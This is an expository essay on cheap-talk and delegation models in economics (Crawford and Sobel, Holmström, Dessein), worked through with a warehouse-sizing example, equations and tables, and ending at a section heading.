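# Why less information is shared when interests diverge: Crawford and Sobel, Holmström, and a manager with many selfish users

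## What sharing information means when interests differ

Strategic communication, a part of economics and game theory, deals with people who know something that another person needs for a decision and who care what that person decides. The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) list expert advice, advertising and legislative decisions among its uses. The field's best-known lesson is that less information gets through when the parties' interests are further apart. But "gets through" can mean several things, and writers who borrow the lesson do not always say which they mean.

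Suppose the owner of a firm has to decide how large a warehouse to build. Her engineer has studied future demand and she has not. The engineer likes big projects, so at any level of demand he wants a somewhat larger warehouse than she would choose if she knew what he knows. But both want a bigger warehouse when demand is high than when it is low, so she should take his figure into account, though not at face value.

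### The terms

The owner is the principal, and she wants a decision that is good by her own standard. The engineer is the agent, who knows something she does not and has aims of his own. When he only reports to her and she then acts, economists call him the sender and her the receiver. His bias, written *b*, is the gap between the action he wants and the action she wants, given the same facts.

A report is cheap talk if it takes no effort or expense to make, binds no one and cannot be checked. These strong conditions exclude costly signals, such as a degree that a job applicant spends years earning to impress an employer, and proof, such as audited sales records that an engineer hands over. In Sobel's notation, payoffs under cheap talk depend only on the truth and the action taken, so a message affects them only through what the receiver comes to believe.

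What she believes depends on how she expects the adviser to report, and what he reports depends on how he expects her to react. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, with the beliefs they justify, in which no one gains by changing only their own strategy. Here, the adviser sends the message that is best for him given how she responds, she takes the action that is best for her given what she believes, and she derives her beliefs from the way he actually reports, using the ordinary rules of probability.

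Commitment is the power to fix a rule in advance and keep to it even when breaking it would be advantageous. An owner has commitment if she tells the engineer "build what you like up to 6,000 square metres" and will not reopen the matter after seeing what the engineer picks. Without commitment, she listens to the engineer and then does whatever looks best to her.

The last two terms are ex ante, meaning before anyone has learned any private information, and interim, meaning after each party has learned their own. The same person can want opposite things at these two times, as some arithmetic will show.

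### The standard example

Most of the theory can be worked through in one small case. The truth, *t*, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. For the warehouse, *t* might be the size that suits demand, with 0 meaning no building and 1 meaning 10,000 square metres. The receiver's ideal action is *t* and the sender's is *t* + *b*. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and that party's ideal, so a miss twice as large produces four times the loss. Sobel uses this as his leading example of cheap talk. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, use it as their running example for delegation and note that much of the delegation literature concentrates on it.

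If the receiver learns nothing, she has to pick one action *a* and live with it. Her expected loss is the average of (*a* − *t*)² over all the values *t* might take:

$$\int_0^1 (a-t)^2\,dt = \frac{1}{12} + \left(a-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The second term is zero when she picks the middle, *a* = 1/2, but her choice does not affect the first. If she learns nothing about *t*, her expected loss is therefore 1/12, or about 0.083, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2,900 square metres for the warehouse. If she learns *t* exactly, her loss is zero. If she learns only that *t* lies in an interval of width *w*, her expected loss is *w*²/12.

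If the sender's bias *b* is 0.1 and the receiver knows nothing and chooses 1/2, his expected loss is 1/12 + *b*², or about 0.093. If she knows everything and chooses *t*, she always misses his ideal by exactly 0.1, and his loss is 0.01. So before he learns *t*, he too wants her to know the truth, and he gains the same 1/12 from it as she does.

This changes at the interim stage, once he has learned *t*. If *t* is 0.4, he wants 0.5, which is what she would choose if she knew nothing, so he would rather she stayed ignorant. With this bias, he prefers her ignorance for any *t* between 0.3 and 0.5. If *t* is 0.6, he wants 0.7, and he would say 0.7 if she were going to believe whatever he said. Before studying demand, he would gladly have committed to reporting honestly, but cheap talk gives him no way to do so.

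### Three claims that are easy to confuse

At least three statements go by the name "less information is shared when interests diverge":

1. The sender can credibly say less. He knows the truth and is free to state it, but she knows his bias and discounts what she hears.
2. The agent gets less freedom, so less of his knowledge reaches the decision.
3. Someone would choose, in advance, that one of the parties know less.

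How credible reports are, and so how much information is lost, is determined in equilibrium, and nobody chooses it. Before the engineer with a bias of 0.1 learned the facts, he and the owner would both have preferred that she know everything. Yet she cannot simply believe his reports, because if she did, he would add 0.1 to each of them.

The principal decides how much freedom to give the agent and must commit to that decision. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) describe a principal who commits to a set of decisions and lets an informed but biased agent choose the one he likes best. She cannot promise him payments that depend on what he does, so the set is her only means of influencing his choice. As Ball and Gao describe the tradeoff, she must give the agent discretion if she is to use his knowledge, but discretion lets him tilt the decision his way. The agent need not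 tell her anything. If the owner caps the warehouse at 6,000 square metres, the agent may still know whether demand calls for 7,000 or 9,000, but that knowledge has no effect on what gets built. The owner would still happily learn the true figure if she could do so without relying on him.

The claim about choosing in advance is that somebody prefers a situation in which a party will be worse informed to one in which that party will be better informed. It can apply even when nobody sends a message or delegates a choice. "Less information is better" is unclear unless we specify for whom it is better and when that is judged. The person who prefers less information may be the one who would have received it, the one who would have supplied it, or an onlooker with a stake in the outcome.

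### When more information can hurt

This third claim sounds wrong at first, and it is wrong for a person acting alone. If the owner has no engineer but gets a free, accurate survey that shows only which half of the range *t* lies in, she builds at the middle of that half, and her expected loss falls from 1/12 to 1/48, about 0.021. If the survey were worthless, she would ignore it and build at 1/2 as before. She can still follow any plan she could have followed without the survey, so her best plan with it cannot be worse.

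The statistician David Blackwell made this idea precise. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, restate his result that passing an observation through a further noisy channel, which he called garbling, never raises the expected payoff of a lone decision maker. Garbling is also the only kind of change to her information that can never help her. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) starts from the same premise, that information is always valuable to a rational maximizer of expected utility. That value is zero when the information would not change what she does. The argument assumes that she reasons well and that nobody else changes their behaviour because of what she knows.

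Without that last assumption, the result can fail. Bertschinger and colleagues illustrate this with two firms that make the same good at the same cost. As a simple example, suppose the price is 12 minus the total quantity the two firms produce, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. The equilibrium is the same if one firm moves first but the other cannot see what it did.

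If the second firm instead sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, it has better information, and nothing else about the market changes. The first firm knows that its rival will see its output and respond, so it raises that output to 6. The second firm's best response is to make 3. The price falls to 3, the first firm earns 18, and the second firm earns 9, down from 16.

Unlike the owner, who could ignore the worthless survey, the follower cannot credibly promise to ignore what it sees. If it could commit to making 4 units whatever it observed, the leader's best choice would also be 4, and each would again earn 16. But once the leader has made 6, the follower earns 8 by sticking to 4 and 9 by giving way. It would therefore break its promise, and the leader knows this in advance. For a lone decision maker, the option to disregard information is always worth having, because nothing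 in the world depends on whether she will use it.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that this reasoning compares the equilibria of two different games. In Neyman's view, the two situations should be treated as parts of one larger game of incomplete information, where a player cannot end up worse off if only that player's information improves. In the duopoly, if the follower could secretly see the leader's output, the leader would still make 4, and the follower would see this, make 4 as well, and lose nothing. The follower is hurt because the leader knows that the follower will be informed.

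This seems right, and it narrows the third claim but doesn't refute it. In many real arrangements the others do know who will learn what, as when firms sign an agreement to pool their data or a network operator announces what it will show its users. In such cases the two games are the actual alternatives, so it is natural to compare them. The harm also occurs outside duopoly. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that almost any game can be changed slightly so that a player has more information but ends up worse off, unless the allowed changes are restricted in advance. They also give conditions under which every player gains when every player knows less.

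They also point out that a game with several players can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and that a change in who knows what can alter even the number of equilibria. Comparing the game before and after such a change therefore requires specifying which equilibria to compare, a problem that doesn't arise with a single decision maker.

### Where the ideas came from

The work on delegation is slightly older. Ball and Gao credit Bengt Holmström's work of 1977 with introducing the delegation problem. He submitted his dissertation, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*, to Stanford in December 1977, according to a footnote in his *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). That article is mainly about a related problem, in which the principal cannot see what the agent does. Stanford also issued his *On Decentralization, Incentives and Control* (1977) as a working paper, and Northwestern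 University issued *On the Theory of Delegation* as a discussion paper in 1980.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the founding model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (*Econometrica*, November 1982). It cites Holmström's 1980 paper, so the two lines of work were linked from early on. Its central theorem established the existence of partition equilibria, in which the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found that the theorem was correct but that its published proof contained false statements. They gave a counterexample to the faulty step and a correct proof.

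The engineering paper *Designing Information Revelation and Intervention with an Application to Flow Control* (Canzian, Xiao and colleagues, 2012) studies a manager whose users send data through one shared server. Each user picks a transmission rate to suit himself, and users differ in how much they value speed over short delay. In the paper's calculations, when there were more than three users, the manager did better if they did not know one another's preferences. Canzian and colleagues wrote that this agrees with Holmström's 1980 paper and with Crawford and Sobel, which they took to show that agents "prefer to exchange" less information when their goals have less in common. They reasoned that because the manager wants to serve all users fairly and each user wants only to serve himself, adding users moves the manager's goal further from any one user's, and each user's selfishness does the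 manager more harm.

The word "prefer" hides the differences between the three claims. Crawford and Sobel wrote about what a sender can credibly say, not what anyone would like to hear or tell. Holmström wrote about how much freedom to grant. In the network comparison, the users send no reports and the manager sets no limits on their choices. The users either know each other's types or do not, and the manager, who exchanges information with nobody, is better off when they do not.

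## An adviser with a bias reports to a decision maker

In Crawford and Sobel's model, neither side can commit in advance to how it will act. The engineer sends the owner a message, and she then builds whatever size she thinks is best. In the standard example, we can work out how much he can tell her with a little algebra.

### Why full honesty unravels

An engineer with a bias of 0.1, or 1,000 square metres, adds that much to every figure if the owner believes him. If she takes 1,000 off every report and demand calls for 6,000 square metres, he does best to report 8,000. No fixed discount helps, because he adds whatever she takes off plus another 1,000. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) notes that in this model the sender can reveal everything in equilibrium only if the bias is exactly zero.

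The argument depends on the sender being able to tell small lies. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* from a game theory course at MIT, uses a case where the truth can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and the bias is 3/16. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw 0 would claim 1/4, since he would then miss his ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. If the bias were below 1/8, the same lie would overshoot his ideal by more than the truth would undershoot it, so honesty would be an equilibrium. But for any given bias, honesty fails again if the possible values are close enough together.

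If the owner can't trust exact figures, she might still trust vaguer ones. The engineer could use only two words, "small" for anything below 5,000 square metres and "large" for anything above. If she believed him, she would build 2,500 when he said "small" and 7,500 when he said "large". When demand calls for 4,500, he wants 5,500, which is closer to 7,500 than to 2,500, so he says "large". He does the same whenever demand calls for more than 4,000.

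Once she realises this, she builds 2,000 when he says "small" and 7,000 when he says "large". But then he prefers to say "large" from 3,500 upwards. As she keeps adjusting, the dividing line moves to 3,250, then 3,125, and settles at 3,000. At that point she builds 1,500 for "small" and 6,500 for "large". If demand calls for 3,000, he wants 4,000, which is 2,500 away from both, so he has no reason to move the line further. The two words still carry information, but "large" covers more than twice the range that "small" does.

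### Deriving the intervals

The same reasoning works for any number of messages. Suppose the sender reveals only which of *N* intervals the truth lies in, and the intervals have boundaries

$$0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_N=1.$$

When the receiver learns that the truth lies between two neighbouring boundaries, she picks the midpoint, since every value in between is equally likely. A sender who sees a truth exactly on the boundary *t*ᵢ can put himself in the interval below or the one above. If he strictly preferred one of them, so would senders just across the line, and the boundary would not hold. So he must be indifferent, which means that his ideal action, *t*ᵢ + *b*, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

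$$t_i+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2}+\frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

$$t_{i+1}-t_i=(t_i-t_{i-1})+4b.$$

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one before. The sender wants to push his reports upwards, and he refrains only because the next message up covers such a wide interval that it would lead to a higher action than even he wants.

These conditions compare only the two nearest messages for the sender on each boundary, but they are enough to ensure that no sender gains by switching messages. A sender picks the message whose action is closest to his ideal, and his ideal rises with the truth. A sender above a boundary therefore prefers the higher of the two actions, one below it prefers the lower, and messages for intervals further away are even worse. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) relies on the same property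 of squared losses in a more complex model.

The *N* lengths have to add up to 1. If the first is ℓ, the total is *N*ℓ + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), so

$$\ell=\frac{1-2bN(N-1)}{N}.$$

This is positive only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, so the maximum number of intervals is the largest whole number *N* that satisfies this condition. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) calculates this maximum by rounding −1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/*b*) up to a whole number. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) instead gives the biases at which an interval disappears. The maximum falls from *N* + 1 to *N* when the bias reaches 1/(2*N*(*N* + 1)). Three intervals are therefore possible if the bias is below 1/12, and two if it is below 1/4. If the bias is 1/4 or more, the sender can convey nothing.

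### How much the owner loses

An interval of width *w* leaves the receiver an expected loss of *w*²/12, as before, and the truth falls in it with probability *w*. Her overall expected loss is therefore the sum of the cubes of the widths, divided by 12. With widths that grow by 4*b* each time, this comes to

$$\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

The first term is what she would lose with *N* equal intervals. The second is the extra cost of their being unequal.

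| Bias | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Owner's expected loss | Engineer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.1458 |

Small biases lead to much larger errors. With a bias of 0.01, the engineer wants a warehouse 100 square metres larger than the owner does, but the owner's typical error is about 575 square metres. The last of the seven intervals is more than eleven times as wide as the first, so the engineer can be quite precise about low demand but only vague about high demand.

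For any bias *b* up to 1/4, the owner's loss under the formula is at most *b*/3 and never more than about 13 percent below it, so halving the bias roughly halves her loss. As the bias shrinks, the number of intervals grows more slowly than the loss falls. It is roughly 1/√(2*b*), so doubling it requires an adviser with about a quarter of the bias.

### The general theorems

Crawford and Sobel proved their results under more general assumptions than squared losses and a uniformly distributed truth. They assumed that each party has a single best action for every truth, with payoffs that fall smoothly on either side, and that both want a higher action when the truth is higher. They also assumed that the sender's best action is always above the receiver's. Under these conditions, every equilibrium amounts to a partition of the possible truths into intervals. The number of intervals has a maximum,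 *N*\*, and at least one equilibrium exists for every number from 1 to *N*\*.

Sobel and Wolitzky both give a short argument for why the receiver has only finitely many actions she might choose in equilibrium. For any two such actions, there is a value of the truth at which the sender is indifferent between them, and his ideal action at that value lies between the two. At lower values he prefers the lower action, and at higher values the higher one. The receiver knows this, so her own ideal action at the value where he is indifferent must also lie between the two. Her ideal and his are always at least some minimum distance apart, so the two actions must be at least that far apart too, and only a limited number of such actions fit between 0 and 1.

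Kono and Kandori corrected an error in a different step. Wolitzky places it in Crawford and Sobel's proof that if *N* intervals are possible, *N* − 1 are possible too. Kono and Kandori first circulated their correction in August 2019, almost 37 years after the article appeared. The standard example does not depend on that step, because if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1 for some *N*, it is also below 1 for every smaller *N*.

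A second theorem ranks the equilibria under a further assumption, which Crawford and Sobel called condition (M). With the first interval starting at 0, its length determines the later boundaries through the indifference rule. Condition (M) requires that a longer first interval move every later boundary further along. The standard example satisfies it, because boundary number *i* is at *it*₁ + 2*bi*(*i* − 1), which increases with *t*₁. Under this condition, there is exactly one equilibrium partition for each number of intervals, and before the sender learns the truth, both parties expect to do better with more intervals.

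It is harder to say how often condition (M) holds outside the standard example, because the known tests restrict preferences and the distribution of the truth jointly. *Strategic information transmission and stochastic orders* (Szalay, 2012) gives separate conditions on each under which there is still only one equilibrium for each number of intervals. The main ones are that the receiver's best action moves at most one for one with the truth and that the distribution's density is log-concave, as with the uniform and truncated normal distributions. Szalay also reports Sidartha Gordon's result that equilibria with any number of intervals exist when the sender wants a lower action than the receiver at the bottom of the range and a higher one at the top. The limit on the number of intervals therefore depends on the bias always being in the same direction.

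In the standard example, communication improves as conflict decreases. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that the receiver gains when preferences become more similar, provided condition (M) holds and the parties play the equilibrium with the most intervals. In *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, Dilmé (2022) studied small biases that vary with the truth and found that communication improves if the parties' aims move closer together uniformly, but can get worse if they move closer only for some values of the truth.

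The interval rule helps explain this odd result. When the truth is uniformly distributed, each interval is longer than the one before by four times the bias at the boundary between them. Suppose the engineer wants too much when demand is low and too little when demand is high. The intervals then get longer up to the point of agreement and shorter beyond it. If he stops wanting too little when demand is high, the intervals there no longer get shorter, so his reports about high demand become vaguer. Dilmé gives the example of replacing a central banker with one who is just as tough on high inflation but more lenient on low inflation, which may leave everyone worse off.

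The model also requires that what the sender wants depends on what he knows. If the engineer wanted the largest possible warehouse regardless of demand, he would always send whichever message led to the largest one, and the owner would learn nothing. Sobel points out that this rules out informative cheap talk by job applicants who all want to look as able as possible.

Even such a sender can sometimes convey information when there is more than one thing to talk about. Wolitzky takes an example from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and wants to sell one of them but doesn't care which. The buyer's value for each good, and for buying nothing, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller knows the values of the goods, and his indifference lets him credibly say which is better. Doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer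 gains too.

### Which equilibrium to expect

With a bias of 0.05 there are three equilibria. In the first, the engineer distinguishes three intervals, and the owner's expected loss is 0.0159. In the second, he distinguishes two, with the boundary at 0.4, and her expected loss is 0.0233. In the third, which economists call babbling, he conveys nothing, and her expected loss is 0.0833. He says the same thing whatever he has seen, so she ignores him, and because she ignores him, he has no reason to say anything more useful. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even when the parties want exactly the same thing.

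*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this multiplicity from a more harmless kind, in which equilibria differ only in the words used. A Parisian calls a house *blanche* and someone in Warsaw calls it *biały*, but both classify the same houses as white. Swapping the words gives a formally different equilibrium, but the listener learns the same thing. The three equilibria at a bias of 0.05, however, lead to different warehouses.

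Applied work usually assumes the equilibrium with the most intervals because both parties prefer it in advance. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, found this unsatisfactory. Picking the outcome that is best for everyone makes sense if people can agree on how to play, but the model assumes that each acts alone. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, add that this shared preference disappears once the sender knows the truth. Whenever there are several equilibria, some sender gets his favourite action under babbling. With a bias of 0.1, that sender is the engineer who sees 0.4.

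Chen and colleagues proposed a different test, which they called "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium fails if the sender who has seen the lowest possible truth would rather the receiver knew it. With a bias of 0.05, an engineer who sees no demand wants a building of 500 square metres. If the owner also knew there was no demand, she would build nothing, which is 500 square metres less than he wants. He prefers that to the 5,000 square metres he gets under babbling and the 2,000 he gets in the two-interval equilibrium, so both fail. The three-interval equilibrium gets him about 667, which he prefers to nothing, so it is the only one of the three that passes.

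Under condition (M), only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes the test. In the standard example, the lowest sender type prefers to reveal itself exactly when the first interval is longer than 4*b*, which is also exactly when an equilibrium with one more interval exists.

The engineer's wish to confess very low demand matters, even though the owner needn't believe him, because such a confession is intuitively easy to believe. An engineer with an upward bias has little reason to understate demand. Chen and colleagues support this intuition by changing the game slightly, so that the sender can prove that demand is no higher than its true level. A sender who sees the lowest possible demand can then prove it, which rules out every equilibrium that fails the test and creates no new ones. Letting senders prove that demand is at least as high as its true level would have a far larger effect.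 The sender who sees the highest demand would prove it, then the one who sees the next highest, and eventually all of them would reveal what they know.

Their other changes depart slightly from pure cheap talk. In one, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver takes every message literally. In another, lying makes the sender slightly worse off. Kartik illustrates such a loss with a sales agent who must forecast demand for a manager. To report a false forecast, the agent has to alter the figures in all the right places and check that they still fit together, and a bigger lie takes more work. As the loss from lying shrinks towards zero, only the equilibrium with the most intervals survives in the standard example.

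Gordon and colleagues reach the same outcome by assuming that the parties share an ordering of messages, so that a higher message never means a lower truth. Suppose the engineer with a bias of 0.1 starts by babbling, saying "large" whatever demand he sees. The owner builds 5,000 square metres, but given the shared ordering she would take an unexpected "small" to mean the lowest possible demand and build nothing. If the engineer sees demand for 1,000, he wants 2,000, which is closer to nothing than to 5,000, so he says "small". He does the same whenever he sees demand below 1,500. The owner then adjusts and builds something when she hears "small", and the dividing line moves up to 2,250. Further rounds bring it towards 3,000. Gordon and colleagues prove that, under condition (M), such rounds of best responses lead to the equilibrium with the most intervals.

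These arguments are not conclusive. The results for small lying costs and for occasional honesty also assume that senders who see higher truths send higher messages. Chen and colleagues note that without this assumption, in a version with finitely many truths, messages and actions, any equilibrium of the original game, including babbling, can survive a small chance of honesty and credulity. An older test by Joseph Farrell also checks whether some group of senders would gain from a new message if the receiver believed it. This test rejects every equilibrium of the standard example whenever there is more than one. Still, people who work together normally share a language in which "large" means more than "small", so babbling seems unlikely to last between them.

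### What each side wants

The engineer's expected loss in the table is always the owner's plus *b*². Her choice *a* misses her ideal by *a* − *t* and his by *a* − *t* − *b*. Squaring his miss and averaging gives her expected loss, plus *b*², minus 2*b* times the average of *a* − *t*. In equilibrium she picks the average truth in each interval, so the average of *a* − *t* is zero and the last term disappears. The *b*² is the same in every equilibrium. As Wolitzky notes, this means that before the engineer learns the truth, he ranks the equilibria as the owner does, however large the bias.

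Given squared losses, the owner and the adviser both do better on average with three intervals than with two, but an equilibrium with more intervals doesn't tell the owner more about every question. With a bias of 0.05, the two-interval equilibrium separates a truth of 0.38 from one of 0.42, because its boundary is at 0.4, while the three-interval equilibrium puts both in the same interval. The owner therefore couldn't reproduce the two-interval report by blurring the three-interval one, so Blackwell's result about garbling doesn't rank them. For this reason, Chen and colleagues call it misleading to label the equilibrium with the most intervals "most informative", as is usually done.

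In advance, both would prefer more honesty than the best equilibrium allows. With a bias of 0.1, if the engineer could bind himself beforehand to report the exact truth, his expected loss would fall from 0.0408 to 0.01 and hers from 0.0308 to zero. Economists call the study of senders with this power Bayesian persuasion, and in the standard example such a sender would choose to reveal everything. The engineer therefore reports only intervals because he cannot credibly say more.

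Outside the standard example of a constant bias and squared losses, the two parties may rank equilibria differently. Dilmé cites work by Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano, who let the bias change in proportion to the truth and found that, with enough disagreement, communication can leave the sender worse off than silence would.

The engineer still shades the truth because he decides what to say after he has seen demand, when the owner's way of interpreting his report is already fixed. If she believed him completely, he could gain 0.01 by adding 1,000 square metres to his figure, whatever demand he had seen. Because she knows he would do this, he does worse by 0.0308 on average than if he told the truth and she believed him. He would give up the 0.01 to avoid that loss, but not exaggerating on one occasion doesn't make her trust him more, since she can't see that he hasn't exaggerated.

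Once the engineer knows the truth, he may also prefer that the owner know less. With a bias of 0.1, an engineer who has seen anything between 0.225 and 0.475 would do better under babbling than in the two-interval equilibrium. In that equilibrium, an engineer who has seen 0.55 says "large" and gets 0.65, exactly what he wants, whereas an owner who knew the truth would have built 0.55. An engineer who has seen 0.9 also gets 0.65, though he wants 1 and the owner would build 0.9 if she knew the truth. Telling her that he had seen 0.9 would not convince her, because an engineer who had seen 0.8 would say the same thing.

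## A superior sets limits and lets the informed agent decide

The owner in Crawford and Sobel's model gets vague reports because she cannot promise how she will use exact ones. In Bengt Holmström's model of delegation, she still cannot pay for results, but she can bind herself to accept any size from a list she announces in advance. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, note that offering such a list is equivalent to asking for a report and promising what she will do after each possible answer. The engineer has the same knowledge and bias as before, so any difference in the outcome comes from the owner's commitment.

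### The best limit

In the standard example the engineer always wants more than the owner does, so the natural limit is a cap, *c*. If his favourite size, *t* + *b*, is within the cap, he builds it and misses her ideal by *b*. This happens whenever *t* is at most *c* − *b*. For any higher *t* he builds *c*. Her expected loss is therefore

$$(c-b)\,b^2+\int_{c-b}^{1}(c-t)^2\,dt=(c-b)\,b^2+\frac{(1-c)^3+b^3}{3}.$$

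The derivative with respect to *c* is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. At this cap, her expected loss is

$$b^2-\frac{4}{3}b^3.$$

Under Ball and Gao's more general condition, the best cap equals the action the principal would choose if she knew only that the agent had reached the cap. Here the engineer reaches it whenever *t* is between 1 − 2*b* and 1, so the principal would choose the middle of that range, 1 − *b*.

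With a bias of 0.1, the owner should let the engineer build any size up to 9,000 square metres. When demand requires 8,000 or less, the engineer builds 1,000 too much. As the required size rises from 8,000 to 9,000, the excess shrinks to zero. Above 9,000, the warehouse is too small, by up to 1,000.

The engineer's knowledge of demand affects the size of the building only when the cap does not bind, which happens in a share 1 − 2*b* of cases. For a bias of 0.4, the right cap is 6,000 square metres, and his knowledge affects the building only one time in five. At a bias of 1/2, the cap falls to 5,000, the smallest size he would ever want. He then builds 5,000 whatever he knows, so the owner might as well decide herself.

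### Asking or handing over

The owner has two simpler options. She can let the engineer decide without limits, in which case his choice always differs from her ideal by *b* and her loss is *b*². Or she can keep the decision and ask for his advice.

| Bias | Best cap | Cases in which his choice reflects what he knows | Her loss with the cap | Her loss if he is free | Her loss with advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
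| 0.05 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | 0.0159 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.0308 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |

When the bias is small, capping what the engineer can build is only slightly better than letting the engineer decide without a cap, but both are far better than asking only for advice. As the bias shrinks, the loss from advice falls roughly in proportion to the bias, while the loss from letting the engineer decide without a cap falls with the square of the bias. With a bias of 0.01, an engineer without a cap builds 100 square metres too much, while the typical error under advice is 575 square metres.

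Dessein made this comparison in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). He found that a principal does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. In the standard example, she does better to let the engineer decide whenever his advice could tell her anything useful. When advice distinguishes *N* intervals, their unequal widths alone add *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3 to her expected loss. If *N* is two or more, this is at least *b*², her expected loss from letting him decide.

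With a bias of 1/4 or more, he can tell her nothing, and the owner's loss from deciding alone is 1/12. Her loss from giving him a free hand is *b*², which stays below 1/12 until the bias reaches about 0.289. Between 0.25 and 0.289, she should therefore let him decide, even though she would learn nothing by asking him. Above 0.289, deciding alone is better than giving him a free hand, but letting him decide under a cap is better than either until the bias reaches 1/2.

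Dessein also found cases where the principal should let an intermediary decide. Suppose the engineer's bias is 0.25 and the owner appoints a manager with a bias of 0.125, who listens to the engineer and then decides. The engineer's bias relative to the manager is only 0.125, so he can credibly distinguish two intervals. The owner's loss is then about 0.052, compared with 0.0625 if the engineer decides freely and 0.0833 if she decides herself. Her loss is still lower with the cap, at 0.0417.

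Keeping a right of veto, however, usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is because an engineer who expects her to overrule him will choose his proposals with her reaction in mind, and she again loses some of his knowledge.

The engineer also prefers a cap to giving advice. With a bias of 0.1, his expected loss is 0.0027 under the cap and 0.0408 when he only advises. Seeing demand could reverse his preference between more and less informative advice, but it does not reverse his preference for the cap, because at every level of demand the cap gives him a size at least as close to the one he wants as advice does.

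Dessein's result assumes that the principal knows which way the agent is biased and by how much. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that if the conflict itself depends on what the agent privately knows, either arrangement can work better. They tested such a case with 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam. A manager had to choose among three projects, and only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. The two agreed on the best project in three of the situations and had opposite preferences in the fourth.

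In one part of the experiment, managers had to delegate but could decide which projects to allow. They allowed an average of 2.6 projects when the chance of agreement was 75 percent, 1.9 at 60 percent and 1.7 at 40 percent. The best numbers for a manager facing a selfish worker were three, two and one, respectively. So managers restricted workers more as interests diverged, but at 40 percent most still left the worker a choice. The experimenters ran the 75 percent and 40 percent conditions in separate waves that differed in some other ways, and included the 60 percent condition in both.

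### Why one cap is enough, and when it isn't

Instead of setting a cap, the owner could forbid sizes in the middle of the range or allow only a few particular sizes. Later writers don't dispute that a single interval of permitted actions is best in the standard example, but they disagree about how much of this Holmström proved. Ball and Gao credit him with proving this result. According to Alonso and Matouschek, he proved that a best set exists in a more general model, but considered only intervals and did not work out the best one. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, read him more as Ball and Gao do.

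In the standard example, a gap in the permitted sizes does not help the owner. Suppose she forbids everything between 4,000 and 6,000 square metres. An engineer who wants 4,700 now builds 4,000, which is better for her, but one who wants 5,300 builds 6,000, which is worse. With all levels of demand equally likely, these shifts cancel out on average. His average excess remains *b*, but the excess now varies. Because her loss is the square of the excess, this variation raises her expected loss over the affected range from *b*² to *b*² + *g*²/12, where *g* is the width of the gap.

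If low demand is much more likely than high demand, the engineer moves down more often than up, so the shifts no longer cancel. Ball and Gao's condition for a constant bias implies that gaps hurt as long as the slope of the logarithm of the density is above −1/*b*. For a bias of 0.1, a gap starts to help only if the likelihood falls to less than about 37 percent of its previous value with each additional 1,000 square metres of demand. Alonso and Matouschek prove that if the density falls this fast everywhere, the principal should ignore the agent and always take the same action. They also find that a cap is best under almost all common distributions if the bias is small enough.

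Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, kept the uniform distribution but let the bias change with the truth. Ball and Gao summarise the result: a single interval remains best if the bias does not change too quickly, and otherwise the principal should allow just two actions. In Melumad and Shibano's model, communication can harm the informed party even if the decision maker can commit to a rule, so the engineer's gain from the cap in the standard example does not hold in every case.

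In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek worked out which set of decisions the principal should allow, for general distributions and for biases that vary with the truth. A single interval of decisions is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. They applied the results to regulating a monopolist who knows its costs better than the regulator, and to the rules under which a legislature considers proposals.

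Gaps between the allowed sizes are much more useful when the truth can take only a few values. Suppose demand can only be zero, 5,000 or 10,000 square metres, each equally likely. If the engineer's bias is 2,500 or less, the owner can allow exactly those three sizes and always get the one she wants, because the next size up is too large to tempt him. If his bias is 3,000, her best list is about 333, 5,667 and 10,333. Each size is slightly larger than she would like, by just enough to stop him choosing the next size up.

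The example follows a pattern that Anesi and Seidmann found for finitely many possible truths. A small increase in bias usually raises every permitted action instead of removing any, and the highest permitted action may exceed anything the principal would want. She still does worse as the bias grows, but the agent's range of choice does not shrink steadily the way it does in Holmström's model.

### What the promise is worth

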